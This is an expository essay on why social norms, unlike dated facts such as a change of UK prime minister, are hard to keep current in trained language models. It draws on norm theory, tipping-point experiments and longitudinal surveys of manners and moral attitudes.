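# Why social norms are harder than facts to keep current in trained models

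## Facts, social norms and how a trained model goes out of date

A large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns patterns from a very large body of text and then produces new text, usually in reply to a user. The text it learns from ends at some date, so as the world changes, both its facts and its picture of what people find acceptable go out of date. It is an open question whether that picture is harder to keep current than the facts are, and if so why.

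Suppose someone asks a model who the prime minister of the United Kingdom is and whether it is acceptable to work from home most of the week.

The question of who is the UK's prime minister has a clear answer. Schumacher (2026), in *UK*, a news report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, dates the latest change to July 20, 2026, when King Charles III asked Andy Burnham to form a government in place of Keir Starmer. Burnham was the seventh prime minister in ten years, so this fact changes often, but always on a known day. The AI company Anthropic publishes training and release dates for its Claude models, so we can work out when a given model went out of date. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a page of specifications, that model's training data end in January 2026 and it was released on June 9. If it answered "Starmer" from its training alone, it was right for almost six weeks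 after release and wrong from then on. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists June 2026 as the end of the next version's training data and September 1 as its release date, so the handover was already six weeks old when that model came out. A web search would correct the answer in either case.

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) uses remote work as its example of a norm that changed. It notes that people once saw working from home as unprofessional or less productive, and that many industries now accept it. A model trained mostly on text from before the Covid-19 pandemic could keep repeating the older view. But that view didn't become wrong on a particular day. A bank and a software firm may still disagree about remote work, as may two managers at the same bank, and no register holds the official answer. An out-of-date reply sounds like slightly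 stuffy advice, and a user may well follow it without noticing that it is out of date.

A *dated fact* is a statement whose truth changes at an identifiable time and which anyone can check against a record. *Lag* is the time between the state of a fact or norm that a model represents and its latest measured state. The lag for the prime minister was 43 days on September 1. To measure the lag for remote work, someone would first have to establish which year's opinion the model's answer resembles, and then find a recent survey to compare it with.

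### Training and the cutoff

Developers train these models in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text by adjusting its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. Nobody labels which parts of that text are facts and which are norms. The model processes a sentence naming a prime minister the same way as an advice column about office manners, and it learns both as patterns in what people tend to write.

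*Post-training* is the later stage, which shapes how the model answers and behaves. Developers do this with written examples, feedback from people or other AI systems, or statements of principle. Anthropic (2026) describes the usual division between the two stages for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its Transparency Hub. Pretraining supplied the language capabilities, and post-training aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its models to act.

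Human feedback is one of the ways norms enter a model. Stanczak and colleagues describe the common procedure. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the probability of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 0 equals exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₀)), where r₁ and r₀ are the two scores. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score well. The score depends on the prompt and the answer, with no term for time, so a judgement a rater made three years ago counts as much as one from last week. The model also learns that rater's sense, from three years ago, of what is rude or unprofessional.

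The *training cutoff* is the date after which no text entered a model's training data. Anthropic lists these dates on a help page and warns that its models may not know of later events. A model's knowledge can also thin out before the cutoff. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, the help page lists July 2025 as the training cutoff, but the specification pages list February 2025 as the "reliable" cutoff, the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. This is probably because people keep writing about any given month for years, so the training data contains less about the last months before a cutoff.

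Developers can train a new model on newer text, but that is slow and costly, and much research has gone into cheaper ways to update existing models. *Temporal adaptation* is any method for making a trained model fit a later period than the one its training data favours. *Knowledge editing* is much narrower and changes one stored association, such as the link between the office of prime minister and the name Starmer, without retraining the whole model.

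### What counts as a social norm

People use the word "norm" for habits, laws, averages and moral rules, and an argument about keeping norms current quickly goes wrong if it switches between these meanings. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a more exact account, which starts from the idea that norms exist only as long as people collectively believe in them. If everyone on earth but one person vanished, that person's furniture would still be there, but the norm of telling the truth would be gone.

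The formal definition comes in *The Rules We Live By*, a chapter in which Bicchieri considers a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. The situations are ones where people's interests conflict but everybody could gain by cooperating. R is a social norm in P if enough members of P satisfy two conditions:

1. They know that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
2. They prefer to follow R, on condition that they believe (a) that enough others in P follow it and (b) that enough others expect them to follow it.

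Bicchieri calls belief (a) an empirical expectation and belief (b) a normative expectation. Some people follow the rule only if they also believe that others might punish or reward them; for the rest, knowing what others expect is enough. In plainer terms, a *social norm* is an informal rule that people in a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not.

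The most important part of this definition is the condition attached to the preference. Suppose a rule says staff should be at their desks five days a week. An employee who would rather stay at home comes in anyway, because colleagues do and the manager would disapprove of an absence. If half the team stops coming in and nobody disapproves, the employee, who would still rather stay at home, no longer has a reason to obey. Norms can therefore break down quickly, and Bicchieri cites smoking and sexual mores as cases where they did.

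A norm can also exist where nobody can be seen obeying it. *The Rules We Live By* cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers. The Ik repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They would have had no reason to do this unless they had a norm of returning favours. A model that learned about the Ik only from records of who helped whom would miss that norm.

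An *attitude* is one person's approval or disapproval, and it can differ from the group's norm. In the early 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported on interviews with landlords in Oregon. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Their attitudes had changed, but their expectations of one another, which hold a norm in place, had not caught up. Bicchieri discusses a similar pattern with the veil: many women may dislike wearing it, but each sees the others comply, assumes they believe in it, and complies too. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A survey that asks people only what they themselves approve of will miss it, so a researcher who uses one to decide whether a model is current may mistake a change in attitudes for a change in the norm.

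Laws are easier to distinguish from social norms. The state sets them out explicitly, with conditions and formal penalties, whereas the origin of a social norm, as Bicchieri puts it, "is not clearly identifiable with a particular moment in time". For updating a model, a law is much like a dated fact. A ban on smoking in offices takes effect on a specific date, but disapproval of people who smoke there has no clear start date.

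Moral principles differ from social norms in that people hold to them whatever others do. "Nobody else pays" is a passable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "all my fellow soldiers did it" does not excuse killing prisoners. Bicchieri concedes that it is debatable whether the line between the two is sharp. This matters because a model's description of a social norm should change when the group does. If the rule is a moral principle, many people would say that the model's own behaviour should stay the same, however many others have changed their minds. Some disputes about whether a model is out of date will therefore be disputes about which kind of rule is at stake.

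### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model can be current in its *knowledge of a norm* but not in its *conduct under a norm*, or the reverse. Its knowledge is what it answers when someone asks what a given community accepts or rejects, and its conduct is the standard it follows in its own answers and actions.

Stanczak and colleagues imagine a model that recommends a bar to someone looking for an evening out in a region where drinking is forbidden or frowned upon. To extend their example, the same model might well have answered correctly if the user had asked whether people there approve of alcohol. In that case the failure would lie in the model's conduct rather than its knowledge, and training it on more text about the region might not help.

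Sometimes the gap between a model and the norms around its user is deliberate. Anthropic tests its models for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contains the same request made from opposite political sides, and another Claude model grades whether both sides got answers of similar depth and quality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% when tested directly, without added instructions. The company chose this standard, and it applies even where nearly everyone around the user holds one of the two views.

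The same test shows that a model's conduct can change without a change in what it has learned. Without added instructions, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of cases. On Anthropic's website, where it has a standing instruction to engage even-handedly across viewpoints, it did so in 60.2%. The model's weights were the same in both settings. A developer can therefore shift conduct quickly, at least somewhat and on this measure, by adding a paragraph of text. There is no reason to think that the paragraph taught the model anything about what people believe.

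When researchers compare a model with surveys, "current" can mean two things. *Snapshot alignment* is how closely the model matches a society's most recently surveyed values. *Change alignment* is how closely it matches the direction, size and timing of the change in those values. Suppose that 30% of a country approved of remote work in one survey and 60% did ten years later. A model that puts the two figures at 58% and 60% has nearly perfect snapshot alignment but very poor change alignment, because it shows a rise of 2 percentage points instead of 30. It would give a poor account of how opinion reached its current level or where it might be heading.

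### Where the question came from

The worry that language models could slow changes in social norms arose soon after the first large models, and by 2021 it was called value lock-in. The argument was that a model trained on the language of one period also learns that period's values, and that people who read and write with its help may keep those values in circulation after society would otherwise have dropped them. Default pronouns were a standard example. English writers used to call any unspecified doctor or lawyer "he", and a model trained on that older usage could slow the shift to "she" or "they".

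In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, a paper on when researchers should release chatbots, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) noted that most language models of the time were static "and thus unable to represent value change". That is a little too strong, because a fixed model may contain text from many decades and may describe quite well how opinion moved up to its cutoff, though it cannot follow later changes unaided. Their point about measurement has held up better. They argued that tests need regular revision because facts, such as the names of current presidents, change and moral standards evolve. Most of their own safety tools were also static and would not register a word like "coronavirus" taking on a new meaning, and a model will keep passing a test that has gone out of date in the same way.

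Dinan and colleagues gave two illustrations of changing values. One was a chatbot that suggests going out to meet friends, which is harmless advice in normal times but would have been illegal to follow in most countries during the pandemic. That change came through law, on announced dates, so it is more like a change of prime minister than a change in office manners. The other was the slow widening of concepts such as bullying, prejudice and trauma to cover more and milder cases. It illustrates the difficulty better, because the words stay the same while people's sense of what they cover drifts.

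Four years later, Stanczak and colleagues wrote that researchers working on model editing and on continual learning, in which a model keeps training as new data arrive, had studied factual updates extensively but had done little on shifting values and norms. They added that even factual updates remained a serious challenge. Their position paper reports no experiment on the matter, and a shortage of research does not show that norms are harder to update. Researchers may have favoured facts simply because facts have clear correct answers, which makes benchmarks easy to build.

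The claim to test is that social norms are harder than dated facts to keep current in a trained model, and that this is due to the nature of norms and not merely to neglect. Surveys of people come first because they show how quickly norms change, and a norm that takes thirty years to shift has little chance to go out of date inside a model. Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude Fable 5 available until at least June 2027, about seventeen months after its training data end, which may be too short a time for many norms to change much. Text records help show whether newer training data contain the newer norm at all, and whether anything in them indicates when it took hold. Experiments can show whether methods that work on facts also work on norms, and whether an edit to a single moral judgement affects only that judgement. Audits that compare current models with surveys measure the lag that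 remains after everything developers already do. Developers' own reports mostly concern conduct, where a company can choose a new standard and date it, so the problem seems much more like updating a fact.

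## The conceptual case: how updating a norm differs from updating a fact

Methods for updating facts in a model start from a simple definition of a fact. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), which presents a way of testing such methods, represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, prime minister, Andy Burnham). An updating method takes a list of new triples and must produce a model that answers questions about them correctly while keeping the rest of its knowledge. Someone has to write that list, which is easy for a change of prime minister because newspapers report the name, office and date, but for a norm it is hard to know what to write.

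An invented country will serve as an example. On March 1, 2026, its capital gets a new mayor, after eight years under the old one. Meanwhile, people there are slowly changing their minds about whether it is rude to turn down a wedding invitation by text message. In 2016, 35% of adults found it acceptable. The share has risen by two percentage points a year, to 45% in 2021 and 55% in 2026. (Approval is an attitude and so only part of the story, but it is the easiest part to count, and the example is meant to give the updater an easy job.)

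### Gradual change

A model that names the old mayor is right on February 28 and wrong the next day, however old its information is. Text from 2019 and text from January 2026 give the same name, and both become wrong on the same morning. With the wedding invitations, the error depends entirely on how old the information is. If it is L years old, the model is off by 2L points, so a five-year lag means a ten-point error. This error grows gradually, so there was no day on which the older figure stopped being right.

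The date on which "the norm changed" depends on how much approval counts as acceptance. If the rise continues at the same pace, the dates are:

| Approval needed | When the norm "changes" |
|---|---|
| 50% | mid-2023 |
| 60% | mid-2028 |
| Two thirds | late 2031 |
| 75% | early 2036 |

Two people can both be right about the facts of a country and still disagree about whether a norm there has changed, because they differ on how many people must accept the new norm. Someone who thinks a bare majority is enough will say that the norm changed three years ago, while someone who requires three quarters of the population will say that the change is still ten years away.

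The arrival of a new mayor triggers a change to one entry on one day. The updater has no such trigger for a rise of two points a year, and polls are too imprecise to supply one. The margin of error is about three points for a poll of 1,000 people and about 4.4 points for the difference between two such polls, so the polls would have to be more than two years apart for the rise to exceed it. The updater could work to a schedule instead. If an error of up to five points is tolerable, a refresh every two and a half years is enough, provided the updater knows the rate of change and the rate stays the same.

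Users are unlikely to report the problem either. "Some people will think that rude" was good advice in 2016 and is still true in 2026, when 45% of adults think so, although its emphasis is out of date. The right answer to a yes-or-no question like "Do most people accept this?" does change at a particular time, but that time is artificial, because the answer switches from no to yes when approval rises only from 49% at the start of 2023 to 51% a year later.

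*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) illustrates a mild version of the problem. It tests whether a prompt can make a model answer as if its training had stopped in an earlier year. Each factual question has one answer before a certain date and another after it. For example, the answer to whether TikTok is accessible in India is no, but it should become yes when the prompt imposes a cutoff of 2020. Words whose meanings have shifted don't have such short answers, so the researchers convert the model's definitions into vectors, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. They then compute c₁ / (c₁ + c₂), where c₁ is the definition's similarity to the older sense of the word and c₂ its similarity to the newer one. The model passes if the score is higher with the cutoff than without it, so its definition only has to move towards the older sense, not reach it. Even this test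 requires a researcher to write down two senses and a year that separates them, which nobody could do for a share that rises gradually from 35% to 55%.

### No timestamp and no register

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains why informal rules don't begin or end on definite dates. He imagines a society that has rules but no legislature, courts or officials. He compares its rules to our own etiquette. If people there doubt what a rule is or how far it reaches, no text or official can settle the doubt. They also can't change a rule on purpose. Instead, conduct that was once optional becomes usual and then obligatory, or people who used to punish a deviation begin to tolerate it and later stop noticing it.

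Hart argues that law remedies this with rules about rules. A "rule of recognition" specifies the feature that identifies the group's rules, such as their presence on an official list. "Rules of change" empower particular people to add and remove rules, and "rules of adjudication" empower particular people to decide whether somebody has broken one. Together these would give someone updating a model a list of current rules, dates for any changes and an authority to settle disputes. Hart adds that the crucial step is people's acceptance of the written rules as the proper way to settle doubts, not the writing itself. An etiquette column doesn't meet that standard, however many norms it lists, because a reader who disagrees with the columnist isn't wrong merely for disagreeing.

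The economist Robin Hanson draws a similar contrast for modern societies, which have both law and informal norms. In *When Lawyers Sing*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that legal systems usually have central authorities such as supreme courts, whose precedents count for more and whom people allow, or even expect, to make changes. Culture has no official authorities, but prestigious elites influence how others interpret a norm, partly through songs, novels and criticism. Hanson writes that norm change is like "what law would be like if lawyers did songs and dances". Someone updating a model can look up what a supreme court decided on a given day, but can't find a similar record for the elites because they never met to vote.

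Hanson also sees a similarity between law and norms that somewhat weakens the contrast. Precedent drifts too, and judges typically present a change in the law as the correction of an earlier error. Advocates of a new norm similarly justify each small change as a better expression of what people have long believed, and many small changes add up to a big one. This makes it harder to track a norm through what people write, because people in the middle of a change may sincerely deny that anything is changing. But even when courts change the law gradually, they publish each change with a date.

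Dated facts also go stale in models, even when the right answer is on public record. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a test with 18 recurring facts that have a clear latest answer, such as which city last held the Summer Olympics or who most recently took office as US president. The models' answers pointed to scattered years, mostly well before their training cutoffs. If their knowledge were uniformly up to date, the answers would all have pointed to a year near the cutoff.

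A register makes it possible to count the failures. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) uses an artificial world of 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities, in which some addresses changed from one generation of models to the next. The researchers knew every past address, so they could separate outdated answers from other wrong ones. In one series, models trained with 30% fresh data named an outdated city for 8% of people. Someone would have to reconstruct the history of a real country's manners before producing a similar figure for them.

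### Variation by community

The invented country has two regions of equal size. In the north, 70% of adults accept a refusal by text message, and in the south 40% do. The national average of 55% is 15 points too low for the north and 15 points too high for the south. A model that answers every user with "a slim majority find it acceptable" therefore understates acceptance in the north and is wrong about the south, where only a minority accept it.

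Averages can also mislead about change. If approval were rising by two points a year in the north and falling by two in the south, the national figure would stay at 55% for five years while the regions moved to 80% and 30%. An updater watching only the average would conclude that nothing needed updating. An uneven mix of training text can cause the opposite error. If northerners write four fifths of the text that a model learns from, the average in that text is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64%. At the national rate of change, the model would seem to be four and a half years ahead of the country, but only because northerners are overrepresented in its training text.

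The updater therefore needs a separate entry for each community and a way to tell which community a user's question is about. Mayors also differ from town to town, but towns have names and boundaries, so a user can say which town they mean. Communities that share a norm often have no name or boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that one person may be a worker, a parent, a club member and a supporter of a political party, and that each of these identities has its own rules about what is appropriate. When a southerner living in the north gets an invitation from a cousin back home, it is unclear which region's manners apply, and the cousins may disagree about it.

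### Continuing dispute

In 2026, 45% of adults in the invented country still don't accept a refusal by text, and many of them say so. Someone who writes that "nobody minds any more" may be reporting what people think or trying to make it true, and is often doing both. An updater who collects such statements as evidence of the norm is therefore also collecting arguments about what the norm should be.

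A record of a norm should also include how much people disagree about it. Andrighetto and Vriens (2022), in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, describe a proposal for measuring a norm's strength. Under this proposal, a norm is stronger when group members agree in what they expect of one another, predict each other's behaviour and beliefs accurately, and have individual expectations close to the group's average. The right entry for the wedding invitations may then be "weak norm, opinion divided", which is informative but harder to fit into a triple than a mayor's name.

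People also argue about facts, sometimes for years, as with the death toll of a war or the winner of a close election. But they usually agree that there is an answer and roughly what would count as evidence for it. Two people arguing about wedding etiquette may accept every poll and still disagree, because one of them thinks the 55% have bad manners. An updater can wait for a court to rule on a contested election, but nobody has the standing to settle the argument about text messages. If the updater switches the model's answer from "rude" to "fine" in 2023, about half the country will think the updater has taken a side.

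### Norms that look stable and then flip

Assuming a steady change of two points a year makes updating easier, because an updater can extrapolate. But many researchers think that norms often change little until the number of people breaking them reaches a tipping point, after which most of the others follow quickly.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that produced such a tipping point. The researchers recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both members of a pair the same picture of a face. The pair earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added a committed minority of confederates who always used a different name.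 In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25% of the population, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where it made up between 25% and 31%, a majority adopted the new name, with final uptake between 72% and 100%. One of the groups that switched had only one more confederate than a group that didn't.

Names for a face are a convention rather than a social norm in the strict sense, since nobody disapproves of people who choose a different name. Centola and colleagues also say that the 25% figure is not universal. Earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%. A recent simulation study, *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), summarizes the literature as finding thresholds of 20% to 30% that depend on how people are connected and how they think.

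*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) came closer to a real norm. Its 1,020 participants formed 54 societies, mostly of 20 people, and chose between blue and green in pairs over many rounds. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one and at random, people began to earn more from green, until everyone would have been better off if all had switched. But when two paired people chose different colours, each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the society who chose the other colour, so switching first was expensive. In the experiment's model, the tipping point is 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p, where b is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and p is the largest penalty. With b/p at 0.14 the tipping point is 43% of the society, and with b/p at 0.4 it is 30%.

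At 43%, none of the six societies gave up blue. At 30% all six did, and at 23% five did. In the societies that stuck with blue, private preferences had shifted completely but the norm had not shifted at all, even though participants knew how and how fast preferences were changing. A model that reported "people here choose blue" would have been right about the norm and wrong about what people wanted. In real societies it is hard to know at any given time whether norms match attitudes or lag behind them, as Andreoni and colleagues note in their later article *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*.

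Outside the laboratory, people also hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for stating in public a preference that differs from the one a person would express without social pressure. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used it to explain why revolutions surprise everyone. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for a public position against the discomfort of misrepresenting a private one. If nearly everyone seems loyal, open disloyalty is risky, so people who dislike the government keep quiet, and their silence makes it look strong to everyone else. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. Kuran later applied similar reasoning to norms in *Ethnic norms and their transformation through reputational cascades*, where people who want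 to protect their reputations push one another into ever more demanding ethnic customs.

A slight change in one person's feelings can reverse a norm. Suppose ten cousins all answer wedding invitations by letter. Each would switch to text messages once enough of the others had. Two of them need to see one other person do it, and the rest need two, three, four and so on up to nine. Nobody is willing to go first, so the norm looks stable to an observer. Then one of the two most willing cousins loses patience and sends a text. The other follows, which is enough for the cousin who needed two, and soon all ten are texting. If that third cousin had needed three examples instead of two, the change would have stopped after two people.

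Real cases of this kind of concealment are well documented. *A Computational Model of Self-Enforcing Norms* (2005), an earlier paper by Centola and others, cites research showing that white Americans in the late 1960s greatly overestimated other whites' support for segregation. It also cites a study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives whose student residents overestimated support for the dietary rules, which they enforced in public but broke in private.

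If a norm tips within a year or two, the change has an approximate date, which weakens the complaint about gradual change. But the change comes with little warning, and a long record of stability is no evidence that the stability will last. Later writing may also misdate the change. Kuran argues that after a revolution, historians see signs of it everywhere and overestimate what people at the time could have known. People who write about a norm after it has changed could easily make the same mistake, and a model trained on their accounts would learn that the change had been under way for decades.

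### The objection that a norm is just another fact

These arguments may prove less than they seem to, because a claim about a norm can itself be a claim of fact. "In 2026, 55% of adults here find it acceptable to turn down a wedding invitation by text message" has a date and a place, and a competent survey can settle whether it is true. The same goes for claims about people's expectations. On Bicchieri's account, a norm exists when enough people have certain beliefs and preferences, and what people believe and prefer at a given time is a fact about them.

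Researchers already know how to measure norms. Andrighetto and Vriens describe a method in which people say what they consider fair in a game about dividing money, what they expect others to do and what they think others consider fair. The researchers pay them for guessing others' views accurately, to encourage careful thought. In another method, people see someone else's possible choices and guess the most common rating of how appropriate each one is. Their guesses reveal the shared standard even if they disagree with it. Such results would give an updater a triple with a date and a community attached, which the updater could handle like any other triple.

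On this view, the differences are all matters of measurement. Many facts change gradually. A city's population changes every day, yet nobody thinks population figures are impossible to keep current. Facts can also be local, like speed limits, or disputed, like casualty figures in a war. Some norms change on a known date because an institution issues them, such as an employer's dress code or a newspaper's rules about what to call a group of people. Governments can also change informal norms. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, legal changes sometimes came before changes in communities' own distancing norms. In those cases, someone who relied on the law to update a model would have updated it before the community norms changed.

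The objection is right about a lot, and population is its strongest example. Population changes as gradually as any norm, yet it is easy to update because a statistics office publishes a dated figure that nearly everyone accepts. So gradual change alone cannot explain why norms are hard to keep current. The difficulty is that nobody publishes a comparable figure for norms, though a society could pay someone to do it.

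### What a survey leaves open

If one questionnaire can cover 50 norms, surveying 500 everyday norms would take ten questionnaires in each community. With 40 communities and 1,000 respondents per questionnaire, one round would take 400,000 interviews. In practice, surveys cover a small selection of norms, in some countries, every few years. This is a good reason to expect models to be less accurate about norms than about heads of government. But it doesn't answer the objection, because the problem is still one of measurement, and records of obscure facts are patchy too.

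Bicchieri's definition depends on what counts as "enough", which differs from person to person. If a survey finds that 55% approve, someone must also decide whether the old norm still exists at that level, and the table of dates above shows how much that decision can matter. The objector can reasonably answer that the model should simply report the percentage. That works well for a sociologist, but a user who wants to know whether to send the text is asking for a judgement, which the percentage doesn't provide.

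Another difficulty is that measuring a norm can change it. Andreoni and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with the tipping point again at 43%, the level at which no society had abandoned blue, but added a poll in the fourteenth round where people could say which colour they preferred. Five of six societies then switched to green. When the researchers instead told participants which colour most people in other experimental societies preferred at each stage, four of six switched. The incentives were the same as before, and only what people knew about one another had changed. Elections can have a similar effect, according to *From Extreme to Mainstream*, which analyses how norms about what people may say unravel when new information shows how many others share an opinion.

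Reporting a norm may change it, whereas a poll about who the mayor is doesn't change who holds the office. A survey showing that most southerners privately accept text messages might end the southern norm against them, and the survey would then be out of date because people had read it. A chatbot that told millions of users the same thing might have the same effect. The difference is therefore in the norm itself as well as in how it is measured. It isn't unique to norms, since a report that a bank is about to fail can also cause it to fail. The evidence that reporting a norm can change it comes mostly from laboratory societies of about 20 students, who had only money at stake.

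The strongest reply to the objection is that reporting a norm differs from accepting it. Hart describes an observer who studies a society from outside and records which actions meet with hostility. The observer can predict people's reactions quite well and could live among them without trouble. But he treats a red traffic light as a sign that cars will probably stop, much as clouds are a sign of rain, while drivers treat it as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't. A perfect set of surveys would give a model everything Hart's observer needs, so the objection largely succeeds as far as the model's knowledge of norms is concerned.

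But models also help write the wedding replies. When a user asks for help declining an invitation, the model either drafts a text message without comment or suggests that a letter would be kinder, and both responses apply a standard of its own. Changing its stored figure from 45% to 55% does not determine which response it should give. If the rule were a moral principle rather than etiquette, the figure might be irrelevant.

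The objector can answer that this is no longer about being up to date. A developer may decide on March 1 that its model will stop recommending letters. That decision has an author, a date and a written record, like the appointment of a mayor. The model's conduct would then be the easier half of the problem, at least to specify. The developer would still have to decide whether 55% approval was a good enough reason for the change, and more accurate surveys would not help much with that.

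## Survey evidence: which norms change quickly and which slowly

In the invented country, approval of declining a wedding invitation by text message rose by two percentage points a year. Measuring real rates requires surveys that ask the same question many years apart, because people don't remember past opinion well. Few surveys do this for norms, and most of those ask what respondents themselves find acceptable, so they measure attitudes rather than norms in Bicchieri's sense.

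### Everyday manners

In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) report the broadest evidence on ordinary manners. Between July 2023 and May 2024 they surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours (including singing, eating and arguing) in ten situations (including a funeral, a library, a bus and a party). Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". The researchers measured each society's norm for a combination by its average rating there.

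Twelve of the behaviours and all ten situations came from a survey that Michele Gelfand and others had run between 2000 and 2003, with 111 to 312 people in each society. The comparison over time therefore covers far fewer than 90 societies. The main analysis has 22, and adding data that arrived after the researchers' deadline raises the number to 26. These are the average changes in the 22 societies:

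| Behaviour | Change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 9 |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 8 |
| Talking | −0.02 | 10 |
| Singing | 0.00 | 9 |
| Bargaining | 0.00 | 9 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 21 |
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 |

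These are small changes for two decades. The scale spans five points, and the average behaviour's rating moved up or down by about 0.2 points. Even the rating for crying, which changed most, moved by only about 0.03 points a year. People still frown on what they frowned on in 2000, and Eriksson and colleagues describe the overall change as little. But the small shifts were consistent across countries. Arguing became less acceptable in 19 of the 22 societies, and crying became more acceptable in all of them.

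Norms could become more permissive overall but stricter for some behaviours because the changes depended on what people object to about each behaviour. The researchers asked some participants whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly find it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. After adjusting for age and gender, they found a general rise in ratings of only 0.03 points, but ratings fell for behaviours that people tend to call inconsiderate. An argument is hard for bystanders to ignore, while someone crying on a bus or listening to headphones in a park disturbs them little.

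Eriksson and colleagues had predicted this much, because they expected societies to put more weight on liberty and on care for others, and less on purity and tradition. But the same reasoning implied that people would become more relaxed about vulgar behaviour, and the analysis found the opposite. They suggest that people may now see vulgarity as a mild form of harm because it offends others. The vulgarity finding looks less secure than the one about inconsiderate behaviour. They cite flirting and cursing as vulgar behaviours that people now judge more strictly, yet the unadjusted rating for cursing rose slightly overall, and rose in 13 of the 22 societies.

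Two measurements twenty years apart also can't show what happened in between. A norm that loosened until 2015 and then tightened again would appear unchanged. The samples were not representative either, since the average participant in the new survey was 27 and more than half were students.

The study found that manners of this kind differ much more between situations than between societies, which weakens one argument for why norms are hard to update, that every community needs its own entry. People nearly everywhere think headphones are wrong at a funeral and fine on the street, according to Mälardalen University's public summary, *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms*. A model with only the world average would give a traveller decent advice about these behaviours in most places. It might still fail on wedding invitations, because much etiquette is local,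 and a survey of 90 societies can only cover behaviours that make sense in all of them.

*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States now and 50 years ago* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) reports a survey in which 555 Americans rated 37 behaviours in 15 situations, such as a class or a football game, on a scale from 0 to 9. Fourteen of the behaviours had appeared in a 1974 study of American college students. Most of the 14 got lower ratings in 2023 than in 1974, and the ratings for fighting and arguing fell furthest.

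Participants in 2023 also rated how loud, aggressive and pleasurable each behaviour was, and how much space it took up. The researchers combined these ratings into an index of how much a behaviour bothers bystanders and how little it pleases the person doing it. The index accounted for 64% of the variation in how far acceptability ratings had fallen. Nuisance to others accounted for all of that. How enjoyable a behaviour was helped explain how acceptable people found it in 2023, but not how its acceptability had changed.

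Americans became stricter over fifty years, while the world became slightly more permissive over twenty. These results conflict less than they seem to, because their lists of behaviours differ. The 1974 list included fighting, shouting and belching, and the list from 2000 included headphones and newspapers. Whether manners in general have loosened or tightened depends heavily on which ones a survey covers. The two studies agree on arguing, which both lists included.

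The American comparison covers only 14 behaviours, and it compares students in 1974 with a broader sample in 2023. The researchers think the change of sample is a minor problem, because in 2023 the ratings of young and old, liberals and conservatives, and people with and without degrees correlated at 0.97 or above. But a correlation doesn't measure differences in overall level, so it would still be perfect if students rated every behaviour a point higher than everyone else did. The change of sample could therefore explain some of the general fall in ratings, though it can hardly explain why the ratings for fighting and arguing fell so much more than the rest.

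### Contested moral issues

Attitudes to some moral issues have changed far more quickly than manners. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, has asked since 1973 whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. The General Social Survey's *homosex* page, which takes its name from the question's label in the data, lists the answers by year. Leaving aside people who gave no clear answer, the share who said "not wrong at all" was:

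| Year | "Not wrong at all" |
|---|---|
| 1973 | 11% |
| 1990 | 13% |
| 2000 | 29% |
| 2010 | 42% |
| 2021 | 62% |
| 2022 | 61% |

These percentages are approximate because they come from raw counts that weren't weighted to match the population. Between 1990 and 2021 the share rose by an average of 1.6 points a year. The rate in the wedding example, two points a year, is slightly faster than this, which is one of the quickest well-documented changes in American moral opinion. Someone looking at this series in 1990 would have seen 17 years of almost no movement and no sign of the rise that followed.

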